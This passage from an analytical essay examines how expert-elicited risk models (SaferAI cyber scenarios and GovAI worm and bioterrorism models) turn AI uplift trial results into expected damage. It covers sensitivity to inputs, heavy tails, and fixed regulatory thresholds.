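The two exceptions among the nine scenarios are espionage and ransomware against large firms, where the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers slightly. Small reductions compound, so if AI lowered each of the four factors by 10%, the total would fall by 34%. All four factors fall in the espionage scenario. In the ransomware scenario, the explanation that AI hinders skilled attackers applies specifically to the size of the ransom.

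The simulated experts' narrower, more symmetrical ranges also contributed. In the earlier example, such a range cut the mean number of attempts by 36% without changing the best guess. If similar ranges also cut the mean number of attackers and the mean damage by 36% each, the total would fall by almost three quarters. AI would then have to raise the three best guesses by a combined factor of 3.8 to bring the estimate back to the baseline.

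This can also hide real uplift. In the data-theft, password-theft and service-flooding scenarios, some factors fell for the same reasons, but increases in others more than offset the falls. One remedy would be to ask experts for the ratio of the value with AI to the baseline, then multiply each simulated baseline value by that ratio. An expert who expected no change would answer 1, and the expected loss would stay the same.

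Wider ranges have the opposite effect. For a lognormal distribution, the mean is

median × exp(σ² / 2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. If the 90% range spans a factor of 10, the mean is 1.3 times the median. If it spans a factor of 100, the mean is 2.7 times the median, and at a factor of 1,000 it is 9 times the median. The human experts' distributions became more heavy-tailed as the AI model improved, so part of their higher total may reflect uncertainty about AI models that did not exist yet. The simulated experts' distributions showed no such trend.

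In the worm survey, a small tail has a similar influence on the expected damage. Halstead and Righetti asked respondents how likely worms were to cause different amounts of damage in 2026, without further progress in AI. The median expert gave a 0.095% probability to damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That range alone contributes roughly $3–5 billion to the expected damage, depending on the typical loss assumed, compared with a median total of $15 billion. Few people can say whether the probability of such an event is 0.1% or 0.02%, but the choice would change the expected damage by billions of dollars.

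Halstead and Righetti also tested whether the shape of the capability and willingness distributions matters. Replacing lognormal distributions with beta ones usually changed the median expected damage by less than 20%. But a median is insensitive to the upper tail, so this check doesn't show that the mean would be equally stable.

The same difference appears when their range for the damage per attack changes. If the range covers 90% of a lognormal distribution, lowering the bottom from $10 billion to $1 billion while keeping the top at $150 billion cuts the median from $39 billion to $12 billion. The mean falls only from $54 billion to $39 billion, because most of it comes from the costliest attacks, which the lower limit hardly affects.

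Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles extreme outcomes poorly, since people struggle to judge the probability and size of rare disasters. They suggest modelling the tail separately, especially for the damage per attack.

### Worms and bioterrorism: total risk and uplift

The GovAI models can be used to compare the effect of the input that a trial would measure with the effects of the inputs that it wouldn't. The calculation in the table below does not appear in either study. Each row changes one input and keeps the others at the study's central values with AI. In the worm model, AI raises only the lone professionals' chance of developing an exploit. In the bioterrorism model, AI meets both the laboratory and the operational threshold. The last column divides the highest expected damage or deaths by the lowest.

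| Model | Input | Range | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worms | Hackers who can develop an exploit with AI | 13–41% | 1.4 |
| Worms | Willingness of all attackers | Medians of the three groups | 8 |
| Worms | Damage per attack | $10–150 billion | 15 |
| Bioterrorism | Laboratory success that AI adds for graduates | 0–20 points | 3.4 |
| Bioterrorism | Number of people | Published 90% ranges | 4.8 |
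| Bioterrorism | Operational success | Published 90% ranges | 5.7 |
| Bioterrorism | Attempts per million people | Published 90% ranges | 100 |
| Bioterrorism | Chance of an epidemic | 10–40% | 4 |
| Bioterrorism | Deaths per epidemic | 0.1–10 million | 100 |

The range of 13–41% is the statistical uncertainty that would remain after a trial in which 10 of 40 hackers succeeded. Righetti gives no range for his 10-point increase because it defines the threshold, so the calculation varies it from 0 to 20 points. For the other bioterrorism inputs, it changes the values for all groups of people together.

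The total risk depends far more on the other inputs than on the one that AI changes in the trial. In the worm model, damage per attack affects the total most, followed by willingness to attack. Even if every lone professional could write an elite exploit, the annual chance of an attack would rise only from 4.2% to 10.7%, because most would still fail at the other tasks. If 25% could write the exploit and AI also made the other tasks easy for them, the annual chance would be 25%. In the bioterrorism model, willingness to attack and deaths per epidemic affect the total most, and each has a 100-fold range.

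Once AI meets the threshold, uncertainty in the graduates' baseline success rate has little effect on the risk estimate. The published range is 0.1–4%, a factor of 40. Adding 10 points makes it 10.1–14%, and the annual chance of an epidemic then varies only from 1.1% to 1.3%. Because the conversion adds a fixed number of points to a low baseline, the estimate depends almost entirely on the trial.

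The relative importance of the inputs changes when the model is used to estimate how many times AI multiplies the risk. In the bioterrorism model, a 10-fold error in willingness cancels out of this ratio if it affects everyone equally, with and without AI. Any error in the number of deaths per epidemic also cancels out. But the ratio still depends on the trial result. With Righetti's other changes in place, the risk rises 3.2-fold if AI adds nothing to the graduates' success, 7-fold if it adds 10 points and 10.8-fold if it adds 20.

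In the worm model, the damage per attack cancels out of the ratio, but willingness doesn't, because in this calculation AI helps only lone hackers. With the authors' values, the assumed trial result multiplies the annual chance of an attack by 1.4. With their capability estimates but the experts' willingness estimates, the ratio is only 1.02, because states are then so likely to launch an attack that helping lone hackers adds little to the total.

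Righetti ran a similar test on his own model, varying laboratory success and willingness for graduates alone. Raising their success rate to 10% leaves the median below 10,000 deaths a year. Raising their willingness to one attempt per million people leaves it below 33,000. Raising both gives a median of more than 100,000. The two changes could easily occur together, so a modeller who tests each input separately could miss most of the increase.

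Shared errors also have a much larger effect here than in the five-step example. For graduates at baseline, multiplying the widths of the six parameters' published ranges gives a factor of about 45 million. If the parameters were independent and lognormal, the 90% range would span a factor of about 2,900. The actual span could be anywhere between these figures if the parameters are positively correlated, for example because more capable people also choose more dangerous viruses.

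The median ranges from Righetti's reviewers span about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the annual chance of an epidemic and three for expected deaths. Each additional stage adds uncertainty because it requires another judgement about the world outside the test, so a precise trial result would narrow only part of the final range.

### Crossing a fixed threshold

If policy depends on a fixed level of risk, a modest change in the conversion can change the decision. For example, the five-step attack described earlier might cause an expected loss of $100 million a year without AI, and a regulator might require action above $500 million. The estimate would be about $250 million with a pass-through of 0.2 and about $760 million with 0.5, crossing the threshold at 0.38. The pilot's published range for the malware step, 0.20 to 0.53, includes values above and below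 that point, so the same benchmark score could lead to either decision.

Righetti's estimate of about $100 billion a year in added harm is even closer to a threshold. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic cost runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Righetti takes $100 billion as the financial threshold.

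His 12,000 added deaths a year, at $8.75 million each, come to $105 billion. If the added deaths change in proportion to the added chance of an epidemic, a trial result of 9 points instead of 10 would reduce the total to about $98 billion. If only 5 of the 10 points carried over to real attackers, it would be about $71 billion. Both totals are below the threshold, but the framework's other condition would still hold because the expected deaths would still be in the thousands.

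The choice between medians and means has a larger effect. Righetti's figure uses medians. With the means estimated earlier, AI adds about 50,000 deaths a year, or $440 billion. That estimate would stay above $100 billion even if the trial showed no improvement for graduates, provided his assumptions about biologists, other people and willingness stayed the same. But such a result would make those assumptions hard to defend, because he bases them partly on what AI can do for graduates.

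Other industries use fixed numerical thresholds. Murray and colleagues cite aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures preventing safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. They want AI risk models to support similar claims, such as 90% confidence that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion if an AI model reaches a certain score.

Claims of this kind are hard to support when they depend on several uncertain judgements. If a claim requires five independent judgements to be right, each must be about 98% likely to be right for all five to have a 90% chance of being right. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this problem partly affects their method, but think using ranges and simulation still allows confident claims.

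The wider the final range, the harder it is to tell whether expected damage is above or below a given threshold. If the estimate is lognormal and its 90% range spans a factor of 100, the upper end of what Halstead and Righetti found for worms, a modeller would need a median of at least $6 billion to be 90% confident that the expected damage exceeds $1 billion, and a median under about $170 million to be 90% confident that it is below $1 billion. For any median between those values, the model supports neither claim. If the range spanned only a factor of 10, the medians that support neither claim would run from about $400 million to $2.5 billion.

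Halstead and Righetti estimate the added damage from the first major worm attack at roughly $1–10 billion a year, a range largely inside the wider zone. A regulator would therefore have to decide in advance who bears the burden of proof. An estimate of $2 billion, for example, would justify restrictions if developers had to show with 90% confidence that the added damage was below $1 billion, but not if the regulator had to show with the same confidence that it was above $1 billion.

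The SaferAI scenarios are further from supporting such a decision. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, and their nine narrow scenarios don't cover the total cyber risk that an AI model would create. A threshold for total risk would need either many more scenarios or an allowance for the ones left out, which would add another conversion, from the modelled attacks to all possible attacks.
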